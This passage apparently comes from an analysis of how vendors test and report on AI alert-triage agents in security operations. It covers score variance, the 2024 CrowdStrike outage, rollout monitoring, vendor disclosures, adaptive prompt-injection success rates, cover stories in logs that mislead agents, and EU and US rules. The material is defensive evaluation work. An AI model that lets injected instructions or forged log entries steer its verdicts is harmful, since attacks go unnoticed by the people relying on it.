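Reused scenarios become less reliable, though, because engineers who see the same failures every week adjust the prompt until those cases pass. The score then rises faster than the feature improves. A vendor can limit this by hiding some scenarios from the engineers and replacing a share of them in each round.

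Because outputs vary, a score can also change when the product hasn't. Suppose an agent always gets 180 of the 200 scenarios right and gets each of the other 20 right half the time, so its true score is 95 per cent. If testers run it twice without changing anything, about ten scenarios will switch between right and wrong, and an engineer could waste a day trying to explain them. About one time in 25, the second score will be at least three points lower than the first. Running each scenario five times cuts this random variation by more than half, though it doesn't test any new situations. It also lets testers see when the agent goes from catching an attack in all five runs to catching it in only two, a change that a single run could easily miss.

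Microsoft describes roughly similar regression tests in its application card for Security Copilot. They compared the outputs of different GPT models for groundedness and for protection against prompt injection and other manipulation. Microsoft reports "consistent or improved performance" but doesn't name the models or give the number of test cases or the size of any change. If there were 200 separate cases per model, a fall of three points could pass as consistent. The listed measures also don't include the share of alerts judged correctly, on which Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did worse in Elastic's tests.

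### The July 2024 outage

The best-documented case of a later change getting past a security vendor's release checks is a 2024 CrowdStrike update, which did not involve a language model. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small update to its detection content that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines.

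CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a feature added in February, which let the company write new detections for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. CrowdStrike defined these detections with 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values.

Nobody noticed the missing value because every test, and every detection that CrowdStrike released in March and April, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the software never needed to read that value. In July, CrowdStrike wrote a detection that did check it. When the software tried to read the 21st value, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

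CrowdStrike's program for checking new content before release passed the update because it was also written on the assumption that the machines would supply 21 values. The company had gained false confidence from months of trouble-free use, all of it with detections that left one field unused. A regression set for a triage agent has the same weakness if all its scenarios come from the kinds of alert that the agent already handles.

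The outage also shows that running an older version gives limited protection. CrowdStrike's customers could choose to run an older release of the main software, and some did so as a precaution, but the setting didn't apply to this kind of detection content, which went to everyone at once. Afterwards, CrowdStrike added the missing checks, began testing every field with real values, and started releasing such content in stages. It also gave customers more control over when they receive it.

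### Keeping a result current

Pinning a feature to an exact model version stops the vendor or provider from silently replacing the model, but only temporarily. In Elastic's list of the models it serves to customers, Claude Opus 4.5 has an end date of 24 November 2026 and Sonnet 4.6 has one in February 2027. Requests to a model fail after its end date, and customers have to choose a replacement themselves. The list doesn't include Sonnet 4.5, even though it tied for first place in the November table. A customer with a pinned model therefore needs to test its successor well before the end date. Everything else can still change while a model is pinned, including the provider's classifiers and the attackers' methods.

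Staged rollout limits the damage from failures that people notice. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to a few thousand machines first, the crashes would have stopped the rollout. Customers would also notice within an hour if a new model refused every request. But a triage agent that starts to miss more attacks may go unnoticed because it doesn't crash. Suppose a vendor gives a new version to 1 per cent of its customers for a week, and they suffer 40 attacks. If recall has dropped from 95 to 90 per cent, the agent will probably miss four attacks instead of two, and the customers may not discover any of them.

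A better way to find quiet failures is to run both versions on the same live alerts and let only the old one act. Analysts then judge the cases where the verdicts differ. If the versions disagree on 3 per cent of 10,000 alerts, analysts have 300 cases to read, which is manageable for a vendor. This method can't reveal attacks that both versions miss, and it roughly doubles the cost of running the model during the comparison.

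Monitoring after release can also miss a fall in the share of attacks detected. Vendors can easily track how often the agent refuses, returns nothing or fails to use a tool, and how many alerts it closes. A sudden change in any of these deserves attention. But in a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day and 100 real attacks, a fall in recall from 95 to 90 per cent means the agent closes only five more alerts a day. If it normally closes about 9,800, the total will often vary by more than that by chance. To detect the fall, the vendor or the customer needs cases with known answers, such as staged attacks added to the queue every day.

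Rollback (returning to the previous version) works only if that version is still available, so a vendor should not wait until the old model's last week to switch. Rollback also doesn't reopen alerts about real attacks that the faulty version closed. If the agent records which version produced each verdict, the vendor can find the alerts that the faulty version handled and run them through the older one.

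A full retest after every small change would be slow and expensive, so a vendor needs rules for how much testing to repeat. The rules below are one workable set.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or new safeguards from the provider | All scenarios several times, and adversarial testing with attacks adapted to the new version |
| New prompt, tool or permission | All scenarios, and every injection that has ever worked |
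| New detection content | Software checks, and sample alerts from each new rule |
| Customer adds or loses a source of logs | Replayed incidents from that customer's network |
| New attack method | New scenarios for the method, then the old ones to check that the fix broke nothing |
| No known change | A small fixed set, every day |

The daily set covers unannounced changes to a provider's service, since none of the other rules would apply to them. It has to be small enough to run cheaply, so it will catch a feature that has stopped working much sooner than one that has become slightly worse.

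Urgent updates are the hardest case. When attackers start using a new technique, customers may need a rule for it within hours, and waiting for a full retest would leave them exposed. The vendor can release the rule immediately, send its alerts straight to analysts, and let the agent close them only after it has passed the tests.

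## What customers can learn from vendors' reports

A customer can decide which tests to repeat after a change only if they know what the vendor tested, on which version and with what result. Vendors often describe their tests but publish the results far less often, especially for attacks on their own AI features.

### Microsoft's card for Copilot in Defender

Microsoft lists eight application cards for its security products, including one for Copilot in Defender. In the May 2026 version of that card, Microsoft names four measures of quality: groundedness (covered in earlier sections), coherence (whether the text is clear and doesn't contradict itself), fluency (whether it is grammatical) and similarity (how closely it matches an answer that an expert wrote for the same input). LLM judges scored the text, and Microsoft says it calibrated them against human labels.

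A summary can be coherent and fluent but still mistake an intrusion for routine maintenance. Similarity to an expert's answer comes closest to measuring whether the output is correct, provided the expert didn't make a mistake.

Microsoft also names nine measures of risk. Four concern offensive content (hate, sex, violence and self-harm) and one concerns copying protected material. The other four, which matter more to a SOC, are direct and indirect "jailbreaks" (roughly the two forms of prompt injection), security flaws in generated code, and "ungrounded attributes" (claims about a user, machine or attacker that the data don't support). Microsoft lists the same nine for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, so it probably didn't draw up the list with security work in mind. The definitions are partly adapted, though, and the one for indirect jailbreaks mentions instructions hidden in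 security alerts.

Under that definition, the product does badly if injected instructions change its output or behaviour. The rule is strict about instructions, but the cover stories that worked in Canale's experiment didn't contain any, so a tester who applied the definition literally might never try a cover story.

Microsoft describes an "ideal" and a "suboptimal" result for each of the 13 measures. It doesn't disclose how often either occurred, how many cases it ran, what score counted as a pass or when the tests took place. It says red teaming came before release but doesn't report what the red team found.

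Microsoft lists "classification accuracy and detection precision" as measures specific to the triage agent. Neither reliably reveals missed attacks, which is what recall is for. Microsoft may well measure recall internally, but doesn't mention it in the card.

Microsoft also says in the card that Copilot in Defender doesn't process images and that the evaluations covered text. But in a separate document about its agents, Microsoft says the phishing agent can resolve an incident after analysing "text and images". A buyer can't tell from these documents whether anyone tested the agent on an email with hostile text inside an image.

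The most useful parts of the card are the limits. Microsoft developed and evaluated the product mainly in English, so a SOC that works in another language knows to test that first. An incident summary covers at most 100 alerts. The safety filters were on during the evaluations, so any results would describe the product as customers use it but would not show how much depends on the filters. Microsoft also advises customers to test the main features on realistic data from their own systems before enabling them widely. That is good advice, and customers could follow it with less work if they knew what Microsoft had already found.

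### Microsoft's other documents

In the card for Security Copilot as a whole, Microsoft reports "strong protection rates" against attacks. "Strong" could describe a rate of 90 per cent or 99.9 per cent, but out of 1,000 attempts, 100 would get through at the first rate and one at the second.

Microsoft's document on its agents covers their evaluation in only two sentences. It also reassures readers that none of the six agents takes an action that can't be undone, since anyone can easily change an incident's status back. But changing it back can't undo what an intruder did before someone noticed the mistake.

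Microsoft's Sentinel MCP server lets AI models search the data in Microsoft's SIEM. According to Microsoft's card for the server, the company runs automated tests before every deployment, and a failure can block the release. The tests check whether the right tools run and whether the queries work. Microsoft doesn't rely on separate manual grading for this product, and its account of the evaluations doesn't mention red teaming or scores. Customers choose the model that connects to the server, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Even if the server passes its tests, they still have to find out whether that model draws the right conclusions from the data.

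Microsoft puts some of the figures missing from the cards on a promotional page, which advertises 78 per cent faster triage of reported phishing, 77 per cent more accurate verdicts and a 30 per cent reduction in the time to resolve incidents. The last two come from the studies by Microsoft's economists, but the page leaves out their warning that the 30 per cent reduction may have other causes. Buyers will find no figures for missed attacks or successful injections in either the cards or the promotional page.

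Microsoft probably has numerical test results, because its transparency report describes internal tools that help product teams and executives follow the results of adversarial testing and systematic measurement. Microsoft has also published 20 application and platform cards since January 2026, using new templates. Adding a few dated results to a card would take much less work than producing those results did.

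### What other vendors publish

CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* reports "over 98%" agreement with the company's own experts, but only for "first-party" detections, meaning alerts from CrowdStrike's own products. The company also promotes custom agents that customers can build on a model of their choice and connect to other vendors' tools, but the figure doesn't measure how well those work. Two other figures on the page, 70 per cent less manual effort and 90 per cent faster response, come from customers' own assessments.

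Google names a measure for its alert triage agent but gives no result. In *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation*, a Google employee who posts as WendyWillner (2025) explains that the company continuously checks "verdict alignment", which is how often the agent and a human expert agree about the same alert. Seven months later, in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) reported how many alerts the agent had investigated and how much time it saved, but gave no alignment figure.

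Google's definitions are more informative than its statistics. WendyWillner writes that Google's agent labels an alert a "false positive" when there isn't substantial evidence to justify further review. The label can mean either that the activity was harmless or that the agent found nothing. Confusing the two was the main weakness of the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested. Google's agent may handle such cases better, but a buyer should ask Google how it tells them apart.

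Google Cloud also discloses that its agent has no queue and doesn't automatically examine alerts beyond its usage limit. A large attack could produce enough alerts to exceed that limit just when the customer most needs them triaged, so the limit may matter as much as the agent's accuracy.

Google has released an accuracy figure for a different feature, which searches the dark web (hidden sites where criminals trade stolen data) for threats to a customer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the feature was 98 per cent accurate in internal testing on what Google described as millions of events a day. If that means it classified 98 per cent of events correctly, it produced 20,000 false alarms or missed threats for every million events.

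Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne describe their safeguards in general terms. Palo Alto Networks' *No More Guessing* explains that the company picks different evaluation methods for different problems and concludes that its products meet "the highest standards of accuracy and reliability", but gives no score to support this. The company's *Agentic Assistant security* covers permissions, approvals and records of the assistant's actions. Buyers can check these controls directly, which makes them better evidence than a general claim of quality. The controls limit the damage from a mistake but don't show how often mistakes occur.

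In a datasheet for its Purple AI assistant, SentinelOne promises "the highest level of safeguards" and says that teams resolve threats 55 per cent faster. In March 2026, the company announced a service that attacks customers' AI applications before release, using prompt injections and other methods. SentinelOne could presumably run the same attacks on Purple AI and publish the success rate.

The table compares the four vendors whose documents are most detailed.

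| Vendor | Results on ordinary work | Results under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, application cards | Measures named, no scores | Measures named, no scores |
| CrowdStrike, product page | One figure for agreement with its experts | None |
| Elastic, score table | Scores for 55 models on separate tasks | None |
| Google, product documents | Number of alerts and speed | None |

Elastic discloses by far the most, and only its table would give a customer reason to avoid a particular model. But none of Elastic's three tests measures resistance to manipulation, so a model could have the best scores in that table and still treat every forged log entry as genuine.

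### What attack figures look like

Cisco publishes attack success rates for language models rather than for its own security assistants. Its public leaderboard shows how often each model resisted attacks, with the number of prompts for each kind of attack. Visitors can see whether a model has one particular weakness or is weak in general.

A Cisco study that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in May shows why a single rate isn't enough. Single-message attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 73 per cent when the attacker could continue the conversation. These longer attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88 per cent of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43 per cent with it on. A vendor that names the model in its product but not the setting therefore leaves out a factor that can halve the success rate of attacks. Cisco sells protection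 for AI systems, so it gains when models look unsafe, and its conversational attacks differ from attacks through text in a log. But the study shows that a company can publish such rates without giving attackers detailed instructions.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, comes closer to what a buyer of a triage agent needs. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. In one test, the model operated a computer through its screen while an automated attacker planted instructions and adapted them. With extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, the attacker's first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a coding test, the attacker never succeeded.

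These numbers are more useful because they are unflattering. They show how much persistence helps attackers, how much the safeguards help defenders, and that the danger depends heavily on the task. But they don't predict how often attacks would succeed against a security product based on the same model. Only the vendor or someone testing the finished product can provide that figure.

### Reasons for saying little

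Vendors seldom explain why they publish so few results. One likely reason is to avoid helping attackers. That justifies keeping a working injection secret until there is a fix, but publishing a success rate doesn't reveal one. A breakdown by type could point attackers to the weakest spot, so a vendor might publish only the rate for its worst type and give the rest to customers in confidence. A determined attacker can learn much of this anyway by practising on a similar model.

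Google has published test results that are more specific than a success rate. Ramsey and Chakravarty describe how the company simulated a recent attack that spread through Axios, a popular software package, and tested its own detection rules against it. The rules caught the middle of the attack but missed the initial entry and the final connection to the attackers' server. Google reported these gaps after using them to write new rules. Customers can learn more from these details than from any claim of strong protection.

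Another objection to publishing figures is that they go out of date quickly, as Elastic's changing scores show. Vendors can solve most of this problem by giving a date and version number with each figure. Descriptions such as "strong" also go out of date, and readers can't tell when. Customers can still use an old figure by comparing it with the next one.

The best argument for caution is that comparisons between vendors can mislead. Suppose one vendor attacks its agent with well-known phrases and reports that 1 per cent of attacks succeed, while a rival uses adaptive attacks and reports 30 per cent. The rival's product may be safer, but a hurried buyer will choose the first vendor's, and vendors will learn to use weaker attacks in their tests. Publishing the method and the number of attempts helps only readers who know what to look for. A common test by an outside laboratory would be better.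 Until one exists, buyers should compare a vendor's attack figures mainly with the same vendor's earlier ones.

Vendors probably also have a commercial reason not to publish how often attacks succeed. The first vendor to admit that 5 per cent of injections succeed will look worse than competitors that admit nothing. No single vendor can easily solve this, but a large buyer can by asking every bidder for the same figures and treating a refusal as a bad sign.

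Vendors can use confidentiality agreements to share much of what is too sensitive to publish. Microsoft works with outside red teaming firms and has agreements with US and British government institutes that let qualified outsiders examine its AI models and systems. It could presumably show a major customer a summary of its test results on similar terms. Small customers have less bargaining power, so vendors should publish the basic results.

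| Information | Who could safely have it |
|---|---|
| Overall rates, number of attempts, dates and versions | Everyone |
| Rates for each kind of attack, examples of repaired flaws, outside testers' reports | Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Attack texts that still work | The vendor and its testers, until there is a fix |

Even where the last row applies, the vendor can tell customers that a weakness exists and which permission to switch off in the meantime.

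### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers

Microsoft and CrowdStrike both advertise certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 on how organisations manage AI. Microsoft says, accurately, that its certificate for Security Copilot confirms that an independent party reviewed how the company manages the risks and opportunities of its AI systems.

An auditor checks whether a company has policies for AI, makes named people responsible for them, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. The standard calls for the company to define how it tests its systems, but lets it choose the tests and pass marks. It sets no minimum recall or maximum attack success rate. A vendor whose agent resists 99 per cent of injections and one whose agent resists half could therefore both hold valid certificates.

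The certificate is still useful, because a vendor without a process for testing and recording its results is less likely to notice when a feature gets worse. Certification also suggests that the vendor has risk assessments and test records, which a buyer can ask to see. The certificate may cover only some of the company's products, so the buyer should also check its scope.

### What the law requires in late 2026

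In the Defender card, Microsoft commits to complying with the EU AI Act, but the Act imposes few requirements on a typical triage agent. Its strictest duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, who must state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system resistant to attack. The high-risk list includes some AI used to run critical infrastructure, but the Act's introductory text excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from that category.

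Tools that watch employees are a possible exception, because the list also includes systems that monitor and evaluate people's behaviour at work. For example, one of Microsoft's agents triages alerts about "insider risk", such as staff who may be taking confidential files. A customer would need legal advice on whether such a tool counts as high-risk. The duties for this group were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to delay them until December 2027.

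Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially. This requirement covers the model, and developers report to regulators and to companies that build on the model. It doesn't entitle a SOC to test results for its triage agent.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software, is likely to matter more. It names SIEM systems and anti-malware software as "important" products, which face stricter checks than most. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and they must also inform affected users. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a prompt injection flaw would probably count, although regulators have not settled how the Act applies to models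 that can never be fully resistant to prompt injection.

Most of the Act's other duties, including regular security testing, start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to keep test reports in a technical file that the authorities can demand, but customers have no general right to read it. The Act covers online services that a product needs to perform its functions, but a security service sold only through the web may fall outside it. The vendors of two similar triage agents could therefore have different legal duties because they deliver the agents differently.

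US federal agencies can set conditions when they buy AI. M-25-22, a White House budget office memo on AI purchasing, has applied to new solicitations since autumn 2025 and directs agencies to monitor the performance of what they buy. But it exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, and an agency might count a SIEM with an added assistant as one. Another memo, M-26-04 from December 2025, requires agencies that buy language models to obtain documents such as a model or system card. That requirement is meant to ensure truthful and politically neutral output, so a vendor could probably comply without measuring how often a forged log entry misleads its product.

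None of these rules gives ordinary customers a published attack success rate, so those who want one will have to require it in the contract.

### What a useful report would contain

A useful report could fit on a page. Suppose a vendor tested version 4.2 of a phishing agent in October 2026, with a named model and the default settings, on 12,000 reported emails that it had kept out of training. Independent experts judged 600 of them malicious. The agent caught 582 and missed 18, and it closed 11,172 of the 11,400 harmless emails and escalated the other 228. (All these numbers are invented.)

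The agent agreed with the experts on almost 98 per cent of the emails, a rate similar to that of CrowdStrike's agent. But these counts also show that the agent caught 97 per cent of the attacks, and that 72 per cent of the emails it escalated were real attacks. A customer that receives 200 malicious emails a month can estimate that the agent would miss about six of them, if the customer's emails resemble those in the test.

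The vendor then let an automated attacker rewrite 300 malicious emails that the agent had caught. The agent closed 2 per cent of them after one attempt each, 9 per cent within ten attempts and 17 per cent within 100. The report would also list what the tests left out, such as emails in other languages, and any serious weakness the vendor had not fixed. Publishing these details would not give an attacker any text they could use.

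Until vendors publish such reports, buyers can ask for the same facts. They should ask before signing, when they have the most influence, and get the answers in writing.

| Question for the vendor | Gap that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Which version, model and settings did you test, and when? | Microsoft's Defender results have no dates or versions |
| How many attacks did the agent catch and miss, and how many false alarms did it close and escalate, for each kind of alert? | CrowdStrike gives one combined figure, and Google gives none |
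| Do your figures cover alerts from other companies' products and agents that we build ourselves? | CrowdStrike's figure covers only its own alerts |
| Did the tests include pictures, attachments and the languages we use? | Microsoft describes text-based tests, mainly in English |
| How often did attacks succeed after one, ten and 100 adaptive attempts, with the filters on and off? | None of the four vendors in the comparison publishes this |
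| Did you test believable cover stories as well as hidden instructions? | Microsoft's definition mentions only instructions |
| How often did your LLM judge agree with people? | Microsoft says it calibrated its judges but gives no figure |
| What happens when a search finds nothing, or when we exceed the usage limit? | Google's "false positive" can mean a lack of evidence, and its agent skips alerts over the limit |
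| Which changes lead to a new test, and will you send us the result? | Microsoft promises tests at every deployment for its Sentinel server but not for Copilot in Defender |
| Which products does your ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cover, and may we see the test records? | The certificate concerns management and contains no test results |
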